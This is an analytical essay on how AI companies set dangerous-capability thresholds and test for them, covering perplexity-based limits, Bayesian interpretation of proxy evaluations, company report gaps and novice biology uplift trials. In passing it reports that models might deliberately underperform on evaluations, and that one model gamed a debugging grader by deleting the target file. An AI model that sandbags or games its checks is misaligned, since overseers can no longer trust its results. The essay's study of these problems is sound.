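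*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) made the technical case a week before the essay. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believes that most of what AI can do comes from the simple process of prediction, and that developers could use the prediction score, log-perplexity, to compare their models and set shared safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI puts the log-perplexity of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and that of GPT-4 at about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the model at 0.76, and OpenAI expects the further abilities at a perplexity of about 2.

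Measuring perplexity avoids the difficulties of biology trials, because nobody has to recruit novices, choose a baseline or decide what "significant" help means. Perplexity also keeps falling long after models have mastered the benchmarks, and it reflects better algorithms, which a limit on computing power does not account for. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one of several measures.

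But developers would have to agree on the text. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI measures perplexity on its own internal source code, which it could hardly ask its rivals to use. Developers would also need a common unit, because perplexity is calculated per token. If one model divides a passage into 100 tokens and another into 125, the second will have a log-perplexity 20% lower even when both predict the whole passage equally well. A score on code could also miss a smaller model trained specially in virology.

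Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which he published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for its actions and picks up skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

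*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes two models that a limit on pretraining loss would have treated alike. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In Lorica's summary, Kaplan also warns that developers held back by such a limit would have an incentive to get more out of training after pretraining, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

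Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. They suggest that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is a question about safeguards, which perplexity does not measure. A developer that must show it has "enough" safeguards must also say which dangers they are meant to prevent, so the decision would still depend on threat models even though the measurement does not.

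Anthropic's proposals for slowing development would instead have companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also adopted a rule that doesn't require measuring a model's capabilities. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

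## What a test result can show about a threshold

The four camps disagree about whether test results determine what a company concludes about its model. Defenders of the frameworks expect a worrying score to change the company's conclusion. Critics of vague thresholds suspect that staff can interpret almost any score to support the conclusion they want, and people who reject fixed thresholds doubt that any score could settle the matter. The underlying question is how much a result on a safe task can reveal about a harm that nobody can test.

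### From a proxy task to a verdict

Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examined this reasoning in two papers. *Declare and Justify* (2024) focuses on the case where a model fails its proxy tasks and the developer infers that it is unlikely to be dangerous.

That inference holds only if the evaluators have thought of every route to harm that an attacker could find. They may manage this for amateur attackers, but a state with its own experts could know routes the evaluators missed. A model acting on its own might notice routes that no person has considered.

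The proxy task must also be a necessary part of the dangerous one. Suppose evaluators test whether a model can work out why a virus culture failed, because they believe every amateur gets stuck there. If an attacker could get around that step, the model might fail the test and still be dangerous.

Finally, the evaluators must have brought out the model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from cybersecurity. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the memory flaws of one common type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

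Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can put a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. They consider the lack of an upper bound less serious for misuse, where evaluators only have to get more out of the model than attackers could. Evaluators have some advantages over attackers, such as access to versions of the model without safety training, but they lose these advantages if someone steals the weights. For threats from a model acting on its own, evaluators would have to find the true limit of its abilities, and the model might underperform on purpose.

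Companies also use today's tests to judge whether the next model is safe to train. They look for precursors, weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart object that precursors and dangerous abilities might appear together, or so close together that no test falls between them. Anthropic's abandoned sixfold buffer also assumed a gap between them, and its staff could not show how large that gap was.

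The two authors want regulators to make developers publish and justify such assumptions, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. They think several of these assumptions cannot currently be justified, so their rule could stop a company's development regardless of its models' test scores. Publishing the assumptions would be useful even if regulators could not halt development, because outsiders could see which one a verdict depended on.

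### Why a pass and a failure carry different weight

A low score is still evidence that a model is safe, even if it proves nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much evidence it provides. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous, meaning above the threshold. Evaluators give it a biology quiz that 95% of dangerous models would pass, but so would 80% of harmless ones. If the model passes:

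P(dangerous, given a pass) = (0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.095 / 0.815 ≈ 12%

If it fails:

P(dangerous, given a failure) = (0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 0.005 / 0.185 ≈ 3%

A pass hardly changes the company's estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous, because most harmless models pass too. A failure cuts that estimate by almost three-quarters, because dangerous models rarely fail. An easy test is therefore much more useful for ruling out danger than for confirming it.

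The next table compares this quiz with a harder test and with the same quiz under poor elicitation, again starting from 10%.

| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Probability of danger after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy quiz | 95% | 80% | 12% | 3% |
| Hard, realistic task | 60% | 5% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy quiz, poor elicitation | 60% | 50% | 12% | 8% |

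Only a pass on the hard task can make it more likely than not that a model is dangerous. With poor elicitation, many dangerous models also fail, so a failure is no longer much evidence that a model is harmless.

Giving ten easy quizzes instead of one would add little evidence, because a model trained on enough textbooks to pass one biology quiz will probably pass the others. Ten passes would raise the probability from 10% to about 38% if the results were independent, but the true figure would be much closer to 12%. Companies rely heavily on such tests. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

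The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model was dangerous would still put the chance at 20% after it failed the easy quiz. Two careful people can therefore accept the same result and disagree about whether it rules out the model having reached the threshold.

A model can also pass a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a debugging task in which a model's output had to match the text of a file. The model deleted the file, output nothing and received a nearly perfect score.

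### What companies' reports left out

Readers can check a verdict only if the company explains how it reached that verdict from the scores. In June 2025, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Zach Stein-Perlman, 2025) reviewed reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that the companies usually did not explain why results that often looked strong meant that a model was safe.

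One of his examples is OpenAI's biology testing of its o3 model. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, a capability that would have put them at its "High" threshold. It reported four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on one that the test was close to losing its value, and it matched or substantially outperformed human experts on the others. OpenAI did not explain why it placed o3 below the threshold, or what result would have changed its mind. Its verdict may have been right, since passing easy tests is weak evidence of danger, but then it must have been based on something other than those scores.

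Google DeepMind concluded in its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model did not yet "consistently or completely" help people through the key bottlenecks in making a weapon. The report gave results for six multiple-choice tests but no human scores for comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) later added experts' scores from other publications. Gemini outperformed the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. The comparison favors Gemini on one of the tests, because the experts had taken a harder version.

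Stein-Perlman also criticises the companies' elicitation. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. If the pass mark had been 0.5, the model would have passed only under the second scoring method.

None of the three companies replied in the discussion under Stein-Perlman's post. One reader defended Anthropic's demanding pass marks, arguing that current tests don't require long-term memory or continual learning, so a model can do well on them and still be much less useful in practice. That is a reasonable argument, but Stein-Perlman wanted the companies themselves to give this kind of explanation.

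### A standard for reporting tests

In August 2025, a group from METR, GovAI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and elsewhere proposed a common standard for such reports. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets out 28 criteria, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how the test was built and graded, how the model's capabilities were elicited, the model's results, how they compare with people's, and how they were interpreted. A report receives one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for meeting only the minimum. The score measures how well a company describes its tests, so a report can earn full marks even if the tests are bad.

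To score well, a company must state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether it chose them before running the test. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of an invented multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert-level skill, because the questions are much easier than real laboratory work. As with the easy quiz, a higher score is only minor evidence of danger and calls for more testing.

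Companies following the standard are also expected to state what evidence would have "falsified" their overall conclusion. In another invented example, a company tells two government institutes in advance that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. The conditions include the model beating the average expert on two or more benchmarks and raising novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. The company would still have to defend these numbers, but because it set them in advance, it could not choose them to suit the result.

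Reed and two colleagues, who had all worked on the standard, applied it to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports predate the standard, and the researchers chose them because they were among the most detailed available. Of the 23 criteria in the tally, eight were fully satisfied by at least one report, another eight were partly satisfied by at least one, and the remaining seven were met by none. None of the reports included an example question, a full account of elicitation or concrete conditions that would have changed the company's conclusion.

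They also found a case where the choice of test version hid a difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models on a harder version, where they had to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio recommended the harder version only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI had not ignored its advice. But readers of that report would have concluded that the newer model was no better at virology.

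For the dispute about verdicts, the most important omission is a statement of which results would lead to a different conclusion. OpenAI sets some warning levels internally. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how it would combine the results into a verdict. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to judge the evidence as a whole, but suggest that companies publish an indicative set of worrying results, which they could revise. Gekker and colleagues, who design evaluations at the company Pattern Labs, go further and want experts to decide what counts as crossing a threshold while designing the test, so that they can later agree on whether the results cross it.

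### The zone of ambiguity

Better reporting would show how a company reached its conclusion, but would not strengthen the evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

Anthropic gives biology as its example of the "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the tests that staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but those tests are not enough to make a strong argument that it is high. Slower studies have not resolved the question, partly because more powerful models are available by the time researchers finish them.

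In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky calls the same problem the "grey zone". He thinks it could be vast and expects companies to spend a long time in it. He thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that a model would cross early enough for companies to avoid imposing serious risk, but late enough for them to persuade the world to act.

Models now pass tests like the easy quiz in the invented example, and nobody has a good enough version of the hard task. Epoch AI found that models' scores had rapidly approached full marks on most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk, although AI systems had mostly been below expert level in early 2023. In April 2026 SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without their biological content filters. The models exceeded all the expert scores on its question-based tests. Their results were also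 strong, but less conclusive, on tests that required them to carry out a task.

### Stronger safeguards without proof

Anthropic had to act on such evidence in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had been far enough below the weapons threshold to need only baseline protections, but it had shown some improvement on proxy tasks for biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching Sonnet 3.7 to give its next most advanced model the stronger ASL-3 protections, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready before they were needed and to start finding their faults.

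Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the proxy tasks, including tests related to acquiring a virus. Some outside testers reported that it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tested before. Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out the need" for the stronger protections, and wrote that it might remove them if further study showed that the model was below the threshold.

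Anthropic's public statements varied in how alarming they sounded. In its announcement, reproduced on Longterm Wiki, the company called the measures "precautionary and provisional". In a press interview on the same site, Jared Kaplan discussed making something like COVID or a more dangerous flu and said "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". Both statements are consistent with a model in the zone of ambiguity, but a newspaper reader would probably have taken the second to mean that the danger was real.

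The tests did affect which models received the protections. Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under the baseline standard, because its improvements in biology were more modest. Stein-Perlman was not satisfied with this reasoning. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but a less capable model can still be dangerous.

The safeguards report also describes the threshold in two ways. In a footnote, the threshold covers help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" a weapon. In the main text, it concerns attackers who are trying to create or obtain a weapon and deploy it. A model that helped only with production would be above the threshold as described in the footnote, but possibly below it as described in the main text. Anthropic could leave the difference unresolved because it was not claiming that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold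 under either description.

By late August 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had also said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities, and that they had introduced safeguards in response. Their arguments for releasing these models now depended less on capability tests and more on whether their filters and security worked. OpenAI later used the same reasoning in cybersecurity, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest threshold. In June 2026, gentic.news reported that Anthropic had judged Claude Mythos 5 to be over its threshold for non-novel weapons but below the one for novel weapons, and had introduced protections for both.

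### When a finding is expensive

Anthropic was able to be cautious about Opus 4 because, it says, it could put the ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost. But the next thresholds cover more advanced weapons work and AI that greatly speeds up AI research, and there the old policy required a pause or slowdown. Karnofsky thought this could do the company extreme damage with little visible benefit to the public, since outsiders would not find the evidence convincing.

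He writes that the company's risk assessment was therefore "subject to distortive pressures", including when staff judged whether safeguards would be strong enough in time. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. His account is credible evidence of the pressure because he worked on the policy from inside. It is weaker evidence that nobody gave in to the pressure, because he helped make the judgements, and people who want a particular answer often do not notice how that affects their judgement.

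Such pressure can affect a verdict without anyone falsifying a result. When it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, staff must decide how many attempts to give the model, which tests to treat as decisive and how much weight to give an alarmed expert's view. If they resolve each doubt slightly in the company's favour, they can conclude "not crossed" even though every choice looks reasonable. Gentic.news argues that the difficulty of measurement creates a general bias towards that verdict, and suggests intermediate warning levels as a remedy.

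A company can also have a legitimate reason to ask for more evidence before taking a costly step. Suppose that filters cost it 1 unit and a pause costs 10, and that either would prevent a harm of 20 units if the model is dangerous. The filters are worth their cost if the probability of danger is above 5%, but the pause is worth it only above 50%. A company that puts the probability at 12% after an easy test should install the filters and keep working on the model. Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish this company from one that has avoided an inconvenient finding.

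Karnofsky prefers to weaken the link between a finding and its consequences, as the 2026 policy did. The reporting standard offers another way to protect the finding, which is to have staff commit to an interpretation before they see the results. Companies could do both. Advance commitments would limit how far staff could adjust their interpretation, but even if an institute held a copy of them, a company could still leave out a test it expected to go badly.

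### Whether acting on doubt counts as success

Defenders of thresholds can fairly count the Opus 4 decision as a success. By Anthropic's summary, its policy at the time required stronger protections for any model it had not shown to be sufficiently far below a threshold. The company applied them to Opus 4 without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous. Epoch AI found the precaution largely justified, although it thought that harder evaluations might be necessary to reduce the uncertainty much. A test that cannot distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one is still useful if responding to the result takes little effort.

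The testing failed as a measurement, though. The threshold concerns how much a model helps people with basic training get and use a weapon, and neither Anthropic nor anyone else could determine that for Opus 4. This failure weakened Anthropic's case for action by governments and competitors. It also left legitimate researchers with filters that sometimes block harmless work, without anyone knowing whether the danger justifies them.

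The tests also become less useful as models improve. In May 2025 they still separated Sonnet 4 from Opus 4. Once every leading model passes them, "cannot rule out" applies to each new release, and a company could put filters on all its most capable models without testing them first. It is unclear whether a lower score would have changed the decision for Opus 4, since Anthropic had already planned to use the stronger protections. Sonnet 4 is better evidence that results mattered, because Anthropic released it without those protections.

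The threshold therefore served mainly to assign the burden of proof, and this worked because the safeguards were practical to implement. At the higher thresholds, the same rule would have made doubt alone a reason to pause. Anthropic changed the policy before its models reached those thresholds.

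## Tests of whether AI helps novices make biological weapons

The claim that thresholds improved testing is strongest in biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) notes that by May 2025 its members' frameworks had nearly the same threshold: whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other resources. Evaluators can test this by recruiting such people, giving some of them a model and measuring how much better they do than the rest.

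The tests range from quizzes to trials in which volunteers work in a laboratory for weeks. So far, evaluators have measured smaller benefits from recent models in tests that more closely resemble laboratory work. Either the quizzes exaggerate the danger, or the laboratory trials have been too small and too slow to detect it.

### Questions about knowledge and troubleshooting

The least direct tests compare a model's answers to questions with people's answers. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte wrote 33 questions about biological weapons for Anthropic, which compared its models with science graduates, with people who had a degree in the field and with people who had a doctorate in it. In Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the pass mark was to match or beat the experts on at least 27 questions. The model beat them on 17.

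The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio published in April 2025, is a little closer to practical laboratory work. Its questions cover laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong, but leave out explicitly hazardous material. The hardest version requires selecting every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Random guessing on five statements would succeed about once in 32 questions, so scores look low even for specialists. Virologists who answered questions in their own fields averaged 22.1%.

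*Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude went from scoring below the experts to scoring comfortably above them within a year. But passing the test had little effect on the company's verdicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat the experts and still needed only baseline protections. The pass mark for that model had been consistent expert-level performance in every subfield. Three months later, Anthropic set the mark at the experts' average, which all its models had already exceeded, and described the test as saturated.

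Developers still use the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives results for the 107 of its 279 questions that need no images, and describes it as a measure of virology knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

Anthropic also gave its models longer tasks, developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science. A model had to work through, on paper, many of the steps involved in acquiring a virus. A score below 50% would help rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and a score above 80% would count as evidence that it had. With five attempts allowed, Claude Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other, but Anthropic's overall conclusion was only that it could not rule out the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55% and about 64%, in the range that was supposed to call for further evaluation, and Anthropic pointed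 out that these scores were below 80%. Setting the cutoffs in advance made the results easier to interpret, but staff still decided how much weight to give each score.

None of these tests shows whether a novice could get the same answers from a model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested this on eight sets of computer-based problems, some of which gave people up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Models working alone often did better than novices using AI, so the novices were not getting the best answers the models could give.

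### Written plans with and without AI

In the next group of tests, participants plan an attack. The two best-known early trials are out of date because they used models from 2023, but they established the basic comparison between people who have AI and people who have only the internet.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a RAND exercise in which teams played attackers. The exercise found no significant difference in viability between plans made with and without a language model. RAND recruited 15 groups of three, according to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. With so few groups, one gifted planner can change the result, and RAND's researchers acknowledged that their method was sensitive to who was on each team.

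In OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, each of the 100 experts and students completed five written tasks, one for each stage from the idea to the release of a biological agent. Outside specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Neither increase was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that the model gave "at most a mild uplift".

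Experts may have gained more from GPT-4 than students because OpenAI gave the experts a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students' version was less willing to answer. The students were older and more experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25. Walsh argued that readers should treat both trials as a guide to better research, not as conclusive findings.

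Anthropic then ran trials that it tied directly to its threshold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it recruited employees and outsiders, who had 12 hours over two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and Deloitte graded the plans. The outsiders averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, and the employees averaged 27% and 57%. Anthropic had registered in advance that an average of 80% with the model would indicate that the model had reached the threshold. The results did not change the verdict on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Anthropic wrote that its next model would quite probably need stronger protections.

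For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic used groups of eight to ten outside contractors, who again had up to two days. It removed the safeguards so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

| | Average score | Ratio to internet-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure. Anthropic still considered the Opus 4 result too close to its limit to rule out that the model had reached the threshold, but it considered Sonnet 4's result far enough below the limit to do so.

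### The limit of 2.8

That limit is unusual because Anthropic says it came from a threat model. Its "threat analysis" indicated that a model would create significant additional risk if it raised performance at least fivefold, and that the risk would stay acceptable at 2.8-fold or less. Increases between those figures are undecided. According to the February system card, the figures describe a trial under "real-world" conditions. Anthropic applied a similar limit to written plans to be cautious, even though a plan is much easier to produce than a weapon.

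Anthropic estimates attackers' chances of completing every step towards a biological weapon with and without an AI model, and relies on a probabilistic model to convert test results into real risk. Neither card shows the calculation. In May 2025 Anthropic said it was withholding the details of its threat models to avoid encouraging attempts.

A simple version shows what such a calculation needs. Let B be the deaths per year that one would expect novices to cause without AI, and let A be the largest addition the company would accept. If a model multiplies novices' success rate by U, and nothing else changes, then:

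extra expected deaths = (U − 1) × B

largest acceptable U = 1 + A / B

A limit of 2.8 then means that the company accepts added risk of up to 1.8 times the baseline. That is a very small risk if the baseline is one expected death a year, but it allows 1,800 more deaths a year if the baseline is 1,000. An outsider who knows only the ratio cannot tell which baseline Anthropic had in mind, or whether its calculation resembled this one.

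The trial could not have produced the fivefold increase either. The internet-only group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have been only a fourfold increase. Anthropic also gave an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible, since it would require a score of 105%. If it means an average score of 80%, as in February, Opus 4 fell 17 points short.

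The trial was too small to show whether Opus 4 was above or below the lower limit. If the ±13 is a standard deviation and each group had nine people, the true ratio for Opus 4 could plausibly be from about 1.8 to 3.6. The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives a range of about 1.2 to 2.5, entirely below the limit. On these assumptions, Anthropic's different verdicts on the two models were reasonable.

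The grading adds more uncertainty. Under the original rubric, Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised scores about 2.1-fold. After Deloitte updated the rubric, the figure for the same model fell to 1.53. That change is larger than the gap between Opus 4's result and the limit. A ratio of partial marks is also a poor substitute for a ratio of successes, because a plan that earns 63% but contains a fatal mistake would fail, just like one that earns 25%.

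The planners also had only two days, while Anthropic's threshold, in the Forum's list of company thresholds, assumes an attacker with funding and up to a year. Extra time might help the internet-only group catch up, or it might let the group with the model correct its mistakes. Anthropic says it is unsure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world.

### Trials in a laboratory

Laboratory trials test whether people can carry out the work. Anthropic ran a small one in 2024 in which eight people attempted fairly basic procedures, some with Claude and the others with only the internet. It saw no sign of uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well.

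In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a far larger trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone with harmless materials on five tasks that imitate parts of making a virus. They received goals but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

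The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with all AI tools blocked, including the AI answers in search engines. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters. Beforehand, everyone took a four-hour course on using AI. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Before the trial, Hong and colleagues registered completion of the three core tasks as their main measure. People with AI did no better on this measure than people without it. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

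Other results favoured AI slightly. The AI group succeeded more often at four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, just short of statistical significance. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got that far. In an analysis they had not planned, which pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

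The top of that range is below 2.8, so Anthropic's limit, taken literally, would suggest that the models of mid-2025, including Opus 4, posed an acceptable risk. Anthropic did not draw this conclusion. In February 2026 it wrote that it had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" and that the results remained ambiguous, and it kept the stronger protections. It had some grounds for caution, because the pooled estimate had not been planned in advance and the trial did not test whether participants could obtain materials or set up a laboratory. But the purpose of the limit is unclear if a result below it could not settle whether the risk was acceptable.

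This is almost certainly the trial that Anthropic supported, although neither Anthropic nor Hong and colleagues say so outright. In September 2025 Anthropic announced that it was co-sponsoring a laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, with the pandemic-prevention charity Sentinel Bio. Hong and colleagues list the Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation as funders, and thank several Anthropic employees for help with the design. They published their results six days before Anthropic described the outcome of the trial it had supported.

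### What a trial of this size can miss

Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. With about 75 people in each group, the study would very probably have detected a difference that large. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were so low that the main comparison depended on the nine people who succeeded.

With five successes in the internet group, at least 13 of the 77 people with AI (17%) would have had to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant. That rate is more than two and a half times the internet group's.

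If AI doubled novices' chances of success from 5% to 10%, groups of 76 would average about four successes without AI and eight with it, a gap that luck could easily hide. A trial of this size would detect the doubling only about a fifth of the time. Detecting it four times out of five would require nearly 400 people in each group, for eight weeks. Hong and colleagues' own estimate, which starts from the internet group's actual success rates, is somewhat more favourable. It gives a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

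The trial is therefore good evidence against the very large effect that the researchers had planned for, and weak evidence against a doubling.

Researchers could learn more without the expense of recruiting 800 people. Hong and colleagues recommend recording how far each volunteer gets, since a pass-or-fail result doesn't distinguish someone who fails at the last step from someone who fails at the first. They also suggest larger pilot studies, which would have shown how hard the tasks were before the researchers fixed the size of the trial.

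### Tacit skill, motivation and skill with AI

One objection to quizzes and written plans is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and find hard to put into words. A model might explain a procedure perfectly to someone who still fails to carry it out. In June 2025, Epoch AI made a similar complaint about companies' biology tests, and Hong and colleagues cite it as a reason for running their trial.

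Their results give this objection some support. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what a correct movement or a healthy culture looks like. Over the weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

However, more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which experts had expected to be hard. Together with Anthropic's pilot, this result suggests that hands-on skill is less of a barrier for some procedures than many biologists assumed.

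*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a SecureBio and RAND analysis of the participants' conversations with the models, found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. It also found that 2026 models give more accurate advice than those of mid-2025. Better advice would not help much with poor manual skills, but if participants failed because the advice was wrong, the 2025 results will understate what newer models can do.

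Participants may also have used the models badly. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture. But those who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so encouraging heavier use would probably not have changed much. Zhang's finding that models often did better alone than with a novice also suggests that novices used them badly. Attackers who practised for months might get more help than volunteers with four hours of training.

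An attacker's motivation is harder to imitate. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for staying to the end. Participants attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, but a committed attacker could work longer hours, study at home and ask other people for help, all of which the study's rules prohibited. However, an attacker would lack the participants' ready-made laboratory, safety training and clearly separated tasks.

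These differences affect both groups, so they do not by themselves bias the comparison in one direction, but the ratio may not apply to real attackers. A determined person might eventually find the answer without AI, which would shrink the model's contribution, or might keep questioning the model after a paid volunteer had given up, which would increase it. The average may also be the wrong figure, since an attack needs only one unusually able novice. In this trial, five people completed the core tasks without AI.

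### Results that arrive after newer models

Hong and colleagues held their trial's first session on 26 June 2025 and published on 18 February 2026, almost eight months later. Participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before it ended. By the time of publication, Anthropic and OpenAI had released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which no participant had used.

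Faster analysis would save some of this time, but recruiting, eight weeks of laboratory work and grading would still take months. A company that releases a new model every few months could not finish such a trial before each release. The trial can still show how far quiz scores overstate practical help, if the gap between the two stays roughly stable from one generation of models to the next. Rodriguez and colleagues' findings give reason to doubt that it does, since better advice should narrow it.

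Their reanalysis also illustrates a quicker method. Evaluators can use volunteers' conversations to see what novices ask and where they get stuck, then check whether a newer model gives correct advice on the same points. This does not test whether a person would follow the advice successfully, but it can produce results within days of a model's completion.

The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from 2026, notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give people with basic training significant help with known weapons. Anthropic therefore no longer depends on a trial to reach that conclusion about novices, and it now tests whether its newest models can replace or speed up expert researchers. The reviewers urge Anthropic to run more evaluations with human participants, so realistic evidence seems to be as scarce for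 this higher threshold as it was for the lower one.

### How much the frameworks contributed

| Study | Who ran or paid for it | Framework given as a reason? | Effect on a verdict about a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's attack-planning exercise, early 2024 | RAND | No | None: RAND had no model to judge |
| Trial of GPT-4, January 2024 | OpenAI | Yes | None: OpenAI called it a starting point for research |
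| Virology Capabilities Test, 2025 | SecureBio | Not for creating it, but Anthropic uses it to apply its policy | Little: Anthropic released models that beat the experts with baseline protections |
| Planning trial for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic | Yes | Helped to justify different protections for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
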